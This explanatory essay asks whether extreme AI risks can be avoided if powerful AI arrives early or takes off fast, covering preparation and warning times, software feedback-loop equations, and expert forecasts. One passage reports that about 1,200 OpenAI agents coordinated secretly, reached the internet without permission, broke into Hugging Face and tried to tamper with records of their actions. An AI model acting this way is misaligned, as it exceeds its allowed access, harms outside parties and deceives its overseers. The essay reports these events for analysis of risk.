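# Can extreme AI risks be avoided if they arrive faster than expected?

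## What the question means

Extreme AI risks are the chances that artificial intelligence leads to mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power. Protecting against them takes time because researchers have to find methods that work, legislatures have to pass laws, and someone has to build factories. The question is whether people can still avoid these outcomes if the danger arrives sooner than planners expected, when some of that work is unfinished. This has become more pressing because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which could speed up later AI development.

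### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how strongly each simple processing unit affects the next. The developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand.

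*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for policymakers the stages of building an AI system. Staff first collect and clean text, images and other data from across the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call such hardware, and the operations it performs, compute. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Rewarding the answers that people prefer is also one of the main tools of alignment, the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Finally, engineers connect the model to other software, such as a web browser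 or a filter for harmful requests, and put it to use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can use the system internally before anyone outside knows what it can do.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI researchers' work as a cycle. Somebody has an idea, such as a new technique that might improve performance, and the team decides whether to test it. Designing the experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. Running it can be as simple as starting the program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and people watch it for signs of failure and intervene while it runs. The team then analyses the results, which suggest the next ideas. Safety researchers go through the same cycle with different questions, such as how a model behaves in a new test. Nearly all of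 this work happens on computers, which is one reason AI may automate it before most other jobs.

### Four extreme risks

The risk that gets the most attention is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues use to mean scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This could happen because training only approximates what developers want, so a capable system might pursue something else and resist correction. In February 2026 they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. Within months there was a smaller failure, in which containment failed but control was not permanently lost. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet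 without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

When people misuse AI for biological or cyber attacks, the danger comes from the user, and the AI may do exactly what it is asked. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill as useful to defenders as to attackers.

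A few people might also use AI to seize power. Coups and dictatorships have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and clerks, and a ruler who automates their work needs less of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect this danger to come before a takeover by AI itself. They argue that AI of intermediate ability could be enough, because taking over is easier for AI when it assists willing humans who already hold some power.

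The remaining risk is war between states racing for AI. A government that sees a rival about to turn a modest technical lead into a decisive military one has a motive to strike, or threaten to strike, while it still can. Fear alone could start such a war, so it could begin before anyone has built the AI that the attacker fears.

### Early arrival and fast takeoff

AI can develop faster than planners expect in two ways. In early arrival, the sequence of milestones starts sooner than forecast, but the intervals between milestones stay the same. In a fast takeoff, those intervals shrink. Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability.

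*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes when powerful AI arrives from how quickly it then improves, known as takeoff. People often assume that anyone who expects powerful AI soon must also expect it to improve explosively. But according to the review, even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its early dates, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Experts also measure takeoff in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time from human-level to superintelligent AI: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and decades to centuries for a slow one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, which would still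 be extremely rapid growth by historical standards.

The difference matters because the two surprises defeat different protections, as an invented calendar can show. Suppose a government expects AI to automate AI research in 36 months, and expects AI that could help an amateur design a pandemic virus in 60. It plans three protections:

- Vaccine factories take 36 months to build, and builders start today.
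- A licensing office that tests models before release takes 18 months to set up. Ministers will start only when AI automates AI research.
- Officials have already drafted an order cutting off public access to a dangerous model. It takes one month to carry out, counted from the same moment.

| Calendar (months from today) | AI automates AI research | Danger arrives | Factories ready | Licensing office ready | Access cut off |
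|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 36 | 60 | 36, in time | 54, in time | 37, in time |
| Early arrival | 6 | 30 | 36, too late | 24, in time | 7, in time |
| Fast takeoff | 36 | 42 | 36, in time | 54, too late | 37, in time |
| Both at once | 6 | 12 | 36, too late | 24, too late | 7, in time |

If AI arrives early, the factories open too late, even though the government started them at once and had two years to spare on its own forecast. The licensing office still works, because it depends only on the gap between automation and danger, which is still 24 months. In a fast takeoff, the office fails but the factories open in time, though only because nobody delayed them. A year's delay would have been harmless on the expected timeline, but in the fast takeoff the factories would have opened six months after the danger arrived.

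Behind the table is a simple test. Preparation time is how long a given protection takes to design, build and put in place. Warning time is the interval between recognising that a danger is coming and its arrival. A protection works only if its preparation time is no longer than the warning time. Work done before the warning counts as a head start, so if P is the preparation time, H the head start and W the warning time, the condition is

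P − H ≤ W.

If automation is the warning, then in the fast takeoff the licensing office has P = 18, H = 0 and W = 6, so it is ready 12 months too late. The government could make up those months by setting up the office in 6 months instead of 18, getting developers to slow down so that the danger comes a year later, or starting a year before the warning. The same three remedies apply to any protection. The government can shorten the preparation, lengthen the time available, or start early.

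Of the three quantities, warning time is probably the hardest to pin down, because it depends on someone recognising what is happening. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse share this concern and suggest agreeing on a trigger point beforehand, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Warning time also differs between institutions. If progress speeds up inside a company before it releases anything, the company's staff may know months before a ministry does. Better reporting to governments would therefore lengthen the ministry's warning time without slowing AI.

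MacAskill and Moorhouse list starting sooner as one way to slow an intelligence explosion (an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less). Faster progress in algorithms today would leave less room for improvement later, so the acceleration would reach the limits of compute earlier and peak at a lower rate. On the invented calendar, that means accepting an earlier arrival in exchange for a slower takeoff, which would preserve the licensing office but might mean losing the vaccine factories. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which of the two the world needs more, and on whether the takeoff would slow as hoped.

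### What "avoided" can mean

A risk can be prevented outright, either because nobody builds the dangerous system or because safeguards keep it from doing harm. It can also be postponed. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a temporary agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, so that people can first use more capable AI to think about how to govern space settlement. Or the harm can happen but be survivable. The capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it is usually called societal resilience. Stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats are part of it.

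Not all of these are possible for every risk. A society with good vaccines and robust power grids can survive an epidemic or a cyberattack that would have ruined a less prepared one. It cannot recover from an irreversible seizure of power or a permanent loss of control, because these are by definition impossible to reverse. Resilience can help with them only earlier, by keeping a partial failure from becoming total. War falls between these cases, depending on how far it escalates.

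Delay helps only if someone uses the extra time to prepare. If ministers spend a year's delay waiting for clearer evidence instead of setting up the licensing office, the office will still not be ready when the year ends.

### From Good's machine to the 2024 warning

The idea that machines might improve too quickly for people to keep up is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that a thinking machine would probably not take long to overtake human powers, and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the remark in a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, described how machines could improve so quickly. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could have a good enough machine design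 a better one, and that this would lead to an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in extermination. Good (1962) also wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, in case several came into conflict.

The best-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, often dated to 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wanted the machine built early, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on its "early construction". In a passage collected at organism.earth, he called it "more probable than not" that the machine would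 arrive within the twentieth century.

That forecast was too early, and a government that had built its defences around it would have spent the money decades too soon. The modern argument for preparing anyway is that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Twenty-five researchers, including Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate, made this argument in the journal *Science* in May 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called society's response "incommensurate" with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress, and cited estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and the paper warned that for AI "decades could be too long."

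Sarma and colleagues set out the opposing case. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot go to a present one, and rules written too early can favour large incumbents or hold back defensive uses of AI. The appeal to catastrophe, if pushed far enough, would also justify almost any precaution. This is a serious objection to costly measures that are useful only if AI comes soon, but a much weaker one to a trained inspectorate or a drafted emergency plan, which cost little and keep much of their value if AI comes late. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), reaches a similar position from uncertainty alone. It argues that because short timelines are plausible, developers need an "anytime" approach that they can put in place if AI comes early.

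Because the timing is uncertain, the 2024 paper proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. These policies cope well with early arrival because they depend on capabilities rather than dates. Whether they work in a fast takeoff depends on what happens once they take effect. A policy that only then starts hiring inspectors will fail if the danger arrives six months later, while one that sends in inspectors already on the payroll may not. Bengio and colleagues asked governments to immediately build the capacity to license, restrict or halt the most capable systems.

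## Why less time could mean more danger

The licensing office on the invented calendar failed because it needed eighteen months and had six. The argument that faster AI progress makes catastrophe more likely in general has four steps. First, protections need calendar time. Second, when AI capabilities grow faster, the time available shrinks by more than the time needed to prepare. Third, new capabilities soon become real power to do harm. Fourth, some of that harm is permanent, so a protection that arrives late may be useless. Most people who doubt the conclusion accept some of these steps and reject others.

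### Protections need calendar time

Extra money and staff can speed up protective work only so much. A clinical trial has to run long enough for side effects to show, and a government has to persuade its legislature. Chan and colleagues write in their paper on the intelligence explosion that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

Extra time before advanced AI arrives may be less valuable than it seems, because those years may be poor ones for safety research. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that researchers can now study only weaker systems and develop methods that seem likely to carry over. Once AI of general human ability exists, they can test it directly, watch how it fails and use it to help with safety research. In his model, safety therefore improves moderately fast until then, very fast for the next weeks or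 months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. If he is right, an extra year now may improve safety less than a few extra months later, and early arrival would sacrifice little safety.

But those productive months come after the system exists and before anyone deploys it. In a fast takeoff with rivals close behind, a developer may not feel free to wait that long. Bostrom's point is therefore a reason to worry less about early arrival and more about a fast takeoff. It also depends on a schedule he assumed, and it covers only research on the AI itself, not other preparations such as building vaccine factories.

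### Danger speeds up more than preparation

AI would help both defenders and attackers, so the danger depends on which it helps more. Suppose a country needs 24 months to protect its people against a new kind of virus: 12 to design a vaccine and 12 to make and deliver it. Suppose also that AI able to help an amateur build the virus is 24 months away, so the country would be ready just in time. If AI sped up all the digital work tenfold, that AI would arrive in 2.4 months. Vaccine design would shrink to 1.2 months, but manufacture and delivery would still take 12, so the country would need 13.2 months and be almost 11 months late.

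In general, if AI can speed up a share f of the preparation by a factor s, a preparation time of P becomes

P × (1 − f + f/s).

However large s grows, this never falls below P × (1 − f), the part that AI cannot hurry.

The clearest case for this argument is Chan and colleagues' contrast between viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to make, ship and administer every dose of a vaccine. Computer security is more hopeful because attack and defence are both largely digital, so they could keep pace with each other. But organisations can be slow to act on what their defenders find. For example, a hospital may have a software fix within an hour and still wait weeks for a night when it can restart its machines.

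The best objection to this step is that the physical world slows attackers too. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI far beyond human ability may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. *The Problem*, an essay on extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly agrees. It says a civilisation that thought 10,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster would not make a trip to the shops 100 times shorter. But it argues that very fast thinkers would plan and simulate more so that they could test less, as the designers of space probes do. They would also favour tiny machines and engineered microbes, which allow quick experiments.

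That answer is speculation about a system nobody has built. For biological attacks, a more modest answer is enough. If laboratory work adds six months to the attacker's schedule in the example, the defender also gains six months, but the vaccine still arrives nearly five months late.

### From capability to power

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the next step in this argument. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the work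 inside. Adoption is slower still where errors are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a laboratory breakthrough takes time to spread, which gives society time to adjust.

Some evidence from biology supports them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in which the nonprofit Active Site tested whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work. Among 153 novices, access to AI made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). So a model that knows a great deal of biology does not automatically make its user dangerous. The trial used mid-2025 models, though, and better ones have since replaced them.

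Slow adoption mostly restrains people who need reliable products and permission to use them, and a terrorist needs neither. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any customer having adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is different from power, and that developers can restrict what a system can access. Such restrictions failed at least once, in the Hugging Face incident, though the damage was limited. Slow adoption can also help attackers, because a water company that takes five years to adopt AI for billing will probably be slow to adopt it for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives strong reason to expect gradual change across the economy, but weaker reason to expect it from the few actors who could cause a catastrophe.

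### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Engineers usually make AI work by letting it fail and correcting it. MIRI argues that this stops being possible when one of the failures could kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems help less than they seem to, because a system that has no chance of seizing power is in a different situation from one that does. Researchers would therefore have to solve many problems on the "first critical try".

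But AI may not go from harmless to all-powerful in one jump. If it doesn't, weaker systems would fail first, engineers would learn from those failures, and governments would become alarmed. Slower progress would then be safer because it leaves time for such warning incidents and for acting on them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that people would use warning shots well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they contrast AI with the Apollo programme, which did learn from a disaster. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the ground. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, a silver-plated wire with worn insulation close to a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers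 understood every component. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer cannot trace the behaviour to a faulty part, and retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

They also expect any clear disaster to come from fairly weak AI, since a superintelligent system would not give people a chance to respond. The public might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, companies could argue that they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence. They cite COVID, arguing that the mere possibility of a laboratory leak should have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, yet most of that research was continuing in August 2025. A note to their essay adds that the United States seemed inclined by then to stop funding it. Even that limited response took five years, which would be too late in a fast takeoff.

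Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception, which is that a shock can help people who already have a plan. After the September 11 attacks, members of the US government who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's rulers used the moment to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. This supports preparing in advance, whether or not one agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's own plan for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

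MIRI wants a halt because it thinks extra time does little good without one. It suspects that aligning superintelligence could take several generations of researchers, and doubts that those in even a well-funded crash programme would recognise a working solution if they had one. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. If preparation takes decades, it hardly matters whether the warning time is one year or six. The disagreement is over whether today's alignment methods really improve with practice, so that each additional year of work lowers the risk, or only hide the faults, so that a slower schedule just delays the disaster.

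Yudkowsky and Soares are probably too gloomy when they call the response to warnings so far "a collective shrug". According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers sent a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research, though their request is still far from being law.

### Control, coups and war

The argument fits biological misuse best and cyberattacks less well. For the other extreme risks, speed causes harm beyond the lost time.

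The risk of losing control of AI also grows as people do less of the research. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more of this work, humans lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, while a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. AI could also take over some of the oversight, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable.

Faster progress could make a seizure of power more likely, because a lead of the same number of months would give the front-runner a larger advantage. Edwards and Emberson, whom Chan and colleagues cite, estimated in May 2026 that openly downloadable models were four months behind the best closed ones. If progress ran ten times faster and the gap stayed at four months, that lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. Courts, legislatures and rival companies can restrain the front-runner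 only while it cannot vastly outthink them. A narrower gap would help preserve those checks, but it would also put dangerous abilities within reach of more attackers, making misuse harder to prevent.

War between states depends on the fewest steps in the argument, because fear alone can start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. The faster AI improves, the less time a government has to find out whether its fear is justified. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, this prevents a war only if the governments involved believe it. Chan and colleagues suggest that advances in fields where defenders have the advantage could make relations between states more stable.

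### When waiting is dangerous too

The argument so far has ignored the risks the world faces while it waits for advanced AI. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes state risks from step risks, a distinction usually credited to Bostrom. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. If advanced AI is a step risk, delay helps only when it makes the step safer, and state risks add up in the meantime.

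Delaying the transition to superintelligence by a year is worthwhile if the proportional increase in its chance of going well is greater than the chance of dying of something else that year. Bostrom credits this rule to a 2021 model by Binder. Suppose a year's delay would raise the chance of success from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%. If the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity is, say, 0.1% a year, it is better to wait. But a person with 40 years left to live faces a risk of death of roughly 2.5% a year, and for that person it is better to go ahead.

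Bostrom considers the timing of superintelligence from the point of view of people now alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and supposes that success would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching at once would then raise life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone, which means any x below about 97%. When he adds safety progress and a preference for sooner over later benefits, the best policy in his model is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deployment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied in *Full speed ahead* that he finds arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

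Bostrom's result is that people who will otherwise die anyway may have reason to accept a high chance of catastrophe, not that early arrival makes catastrophe less likely. In a preface to the online version, he explains that he left out a planned second analysis, on minimising the risk to humanity's whole future, because of length. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors should accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity, so better safety methods could tempt one of them to launch sooner and might not always lower the total risk.

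The distinction also applies within AI. Misuse and war are partly state risks, because the exposure continues for every year that dangerous models exist without good defences. More advanced AI could in principle supply those defences, which would be a reason to get through this period quickly. But the exposure lasts until someone has built the defences, and for pandemics much of that work cannot be sped up by AI.

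Another argument for early arrival is that there would be less spare hardware and fewer competing projects. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that if chips keep improving while the key ideas are missing, there will be plenty of spare hardware when the ideas come. The intelligence explosion would then be faster, leaving less opportunity to respond, and small projects, which are less likely to be careful, could take part.

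Bostrom himself used this to argue for slower progress in hardware. He thought faster hardware was bad on balance, partly because it would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding. The argument that an early arrival would avoid a stock of spare hardware has also lost some of its force since 2014, because much of that hardware is already in place. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI can do such work at today's running costs.

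### What experts expect

In a pilot study, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute put some of these questions to 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events (METR, 2025). The study defined acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, or three times the earlier pace. Effective compute combines hardware with better algorithms. A model that uses twice the compute, with algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute.

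| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than humans at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

Once they imagined AI that could carry out long research projects, the two groups nearly agreed on acceleration but remained far apart on its consequences. When asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups gave much higher probabilities of extreme events. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, which left the gap in place. For example, doubling risks of 0.4% and 18% gives 0.8% and 36%.

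The extreme events were rough signs of upheaval, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or world energy use halving or doubling within a year. Doubling energy use could mean a boom as easily as a catastrophe, so "over 18%" is not an estimate of extreme risk. The groups may also have pictured different futures. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. Much of their dispute is therefore about how quickly capability becomes power, the same question Narayanan and Kapoor raise. The study had 18 participants, some of whose estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR itself calls the results only suggestive.

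Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen described it as making other AI risks worse ("It just speeds up other threat models," one said), and 17 worried that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Yet 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers, who said they had seen the pace of progress from the inside. Some sceptics answered that companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors.

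Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and these 25 agreed. They found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. That 20 of the 25 shared the concern is therefore weak evidence of how common it is among all AI researchers. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments informed people find convincing, and that a person can doubt an explosion and still worry about it.

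Past accuracy does not settle whom to believe either. When Epoch AI checked forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later. Superforecasters also do not always expect slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median date for AI that succeeds at 80% of day-long software tasks was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

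The pilot is also hard to use as evidence that speed is dangerous, because a world with threefold acceleration before 2029 probably has more capable AI than a world without it. The forecasters may have been reacting to the capability rather than the pace. A direct test would hold the capability fixed and ask how the risk changes if the world gets there in two years instead of six. Sarma and colleagues argue for conditional questions in general, because an official can't tell from a bare probability of 20% whether any particular action would change it. They also want forecasters to say whether they disagree about facts, theories or values. The dispute over waiting involves all three. Even two people who agree on every probability can choose different dates if one judges by the survival of humanity and the other by the lives of people now living.

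## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rest on a feedback loop. A developer uses its AI models alongside its human staff to find better algorithms, better training data and cheaper ways to run a model, then builds these into the next model. The new model can do more of the research, do it better, or run so cheaply that more copies can work at once. This gives the developer more research labour, which it uses to build the model after that.

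Older technologies have similar feedback loops. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on chips, but a faster chip speeds up only part of the design work, and people do the rest at their usual pace. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could be different because it may take over a growing share of the research, so that each improvement speeds up more of the work than the last.

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on how many tokens, or small pieces of text, AI models can produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models in one test of AI research used about 500,000 in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. Frontier developers employ only thousands of human researchers.

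The loop can run through software or hardware, but software is much quicker. A developer can use a better algorithm almost as soon as it has one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for algorithms, found changes that cut the time needed to train language models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). A better chip design has to be manufactured first, which can take years. Much of the recent work is therefore about whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips stays the same.

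### A growth equation for software

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation. A stands for the quality of a developer's software, for example how efficiently it uses compute, and E stands for research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same absolute amount each month, so the percentage improvement shrinks over time.

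As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation it grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues assume the same for improvements that make each AI researcher more capable instead of cheaper, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. If E is proportional to A, the percentage growth rate of software quality is proportional to

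A^(λ−β).

So if λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as the software gets better. Researchers usually express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. When progress is steady, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. Under full automation, each doubling of software quality also doubles the labour. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, the same time if r is exactly 1, and more time if r is below 1.

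The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. From the history of three subfields of AI research they get central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging over the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Chan and colleagues use these averages to work out how soon progress would be ten times as fast as today. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is roughly how long software improvements currently need to double the efficiency of training. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. Progress is ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings take

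4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year of software progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result depends heavily on the difference between λ and β. The table applies the same equation to other values.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement in software needed for tenfold speed | Time to tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | about 370-fold | 17 months |
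| 0.2 | 87% | 100,000-fold | 31 months |
| 0.1 | 93% | 10 billion-fold | 5 years |
| 0 | 100% | none is enough | never |
| −0.1 | 107% | none is enough | never, and progress slows |

If the difference is 0.1, r is still above 1, but software would have to become 10 billion times better before progress was ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. A weak loop might therefore reach those limits before progress sped up tenfold.

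The average λ of 1.40 is oddly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that λ is at most 1 in the standard economic model, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r is still about 1.4, progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

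AI progress as a whole would speed up less than software progress. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. On that split, if software progress became ten times as fast and compute kept growing at its old pace, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast. On the other hand, the 17-month example starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI systems first begin doing research.

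### How uncertain the estimates are

Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down after full automation.

Some of the likely errors make the estimates of r too high. Developers were rapidly adding compute in the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the extra compute. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore gain less from such ideas.

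Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out post-training and the software tools around an AI model, both of which have improved a great deal. They also treat a more capable workforce as merely a larger one, although one brilliant researcher may solve a problem that any number of mediocre ones cannot. Ord regards a model based on efficiency alone as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

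Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. The count depends on where they drew the field's boundaries, and it is unclear which way this measure biases the result. Economists have also tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year, while software in the example doubles every few weeks. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. The estimates make an explosion plausible, but they are much too imprecise to predict when one would happen.

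### Compute for experiments

The growth equation leaves out the computers researchers need to test their ideas. If a developer had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. They could compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, but it is unclear how much this would help.

To answer this, Whitfill and Wu examined spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly have changed the mix. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for an explosion to depend on the same condition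 as before, λ greater than β. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps useful research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves.

The same 27 yearly observations gave opposite answers about whether research labour can replace compute. Counting compute in ordinary units gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour could replace compute easily. Counting the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model instead gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized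 experiment rose faster than wages.

Which answer is right depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues find evidence that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but that the benefits of other improvements appear only at scale. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate also relies on a questionable assumption. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this essentially assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed.

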